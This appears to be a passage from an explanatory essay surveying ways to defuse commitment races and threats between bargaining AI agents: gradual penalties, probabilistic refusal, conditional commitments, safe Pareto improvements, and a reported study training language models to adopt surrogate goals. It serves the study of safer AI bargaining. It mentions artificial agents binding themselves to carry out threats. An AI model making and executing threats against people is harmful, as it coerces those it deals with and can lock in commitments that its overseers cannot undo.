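*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* disputes the time pressure. An agent can refuse to simulate the other until it has chosen its own commitment, and can take as long as it likes to choose. It should then claim a moderate share and attach a penalty that grows gradually if the two claims overlap. In the essay's example, each side claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The share *x* that each ends up with satisfies

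$$x = 49 - 0.5\,(51 - x)$$

so *x* = 47. The overlap costs each side three points compared with an even split, which is far better than a war. But larger overlaps are still expensive. By the same rule, two sides that each claimed 60% would end up with 20% each.

The essay's author at first thought this would probably work, but within days found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception and yield to any agent that turned itself into a rock before learning of the exception. The exception can't have encouraged that agent to become a rock, so it seems harmless, and it avoids a fight. But if many agents add it, an agent that commits rashly and in ignorance does better than one that thinks first, so the race to commit returns. The author still thinks gradual penalties could keep small overlaps from turning into disasters.

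Refusing with a certain probability also works for bargaining. In the example above, B could accept A's offer of $33.33 with a probability just under three-quarters. A would then average slightly less than the $50 that B considers fair, so it would gain nothing by demanding $66.67, and the two would still usually reach a deal. This lets agents with different standards of fairness avoid most fights. But it deters only an agent that takes B's policy into account before committing. An agent that has already bound itself, expecting B to give in, can't respond to the incentive.

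Agents could instead make commitments that depend on each other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a scheme from 2010 in which each player in a prisoner's dilemma commits to cooperate if the other makes the same commitment. Mutual cooperation then becomes stable. But agents must reveal their commitments or even their source code, which may be impractical and would also help a procedure-punisher identify them.

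Several recent works try to make conflict less harmful without settling who should give way. They look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, however they would have bargained originally. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), countries with rival claims to a territory can agree to replace the real contest with a "token game" that has better outcomes for both. An observer can check afterwards whether they kept the agreement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) develops the idea for players who can bind themselves jointly before they play. Every outcome of the substitute game is better for both players than the corresponding original outcome, so they don't need to agree on how the original game would have gone.

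A related method gives an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what matters. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob has an artificial agent that decides for him, and he makes it care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. Unlike a commitment never to give in, this doesn't make Alice worse off, so she has no reason to race to prevent it. But the method works only if she believes that the agent treats both threats alike.

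Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could do this, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly harmless one. Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training the model on suitable examples worked much better. Another method worked about as well, in which the model detects a harmless threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and responds to the translation in a fresh context. The fresh context matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in. The translation method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behavior. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model. The tests measured how consistently models respond, not whether a real adversary would believe them.

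A surrogate goal could protect a follower of T from a strategic punisher, who cares only about whether her threat works, but not from a sincere punisher, who wants the real harm. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that safe Pareto improvements such as surrogate goals are unusually robust because they don't shift bargaining power or require agreement about fairness, but warns that artificial agents or the people overseeing them might first make commitments that rule them out. For example, an agent that has already bound itself to carry out a particular threat may no longer be free to accept a harmless substitute.
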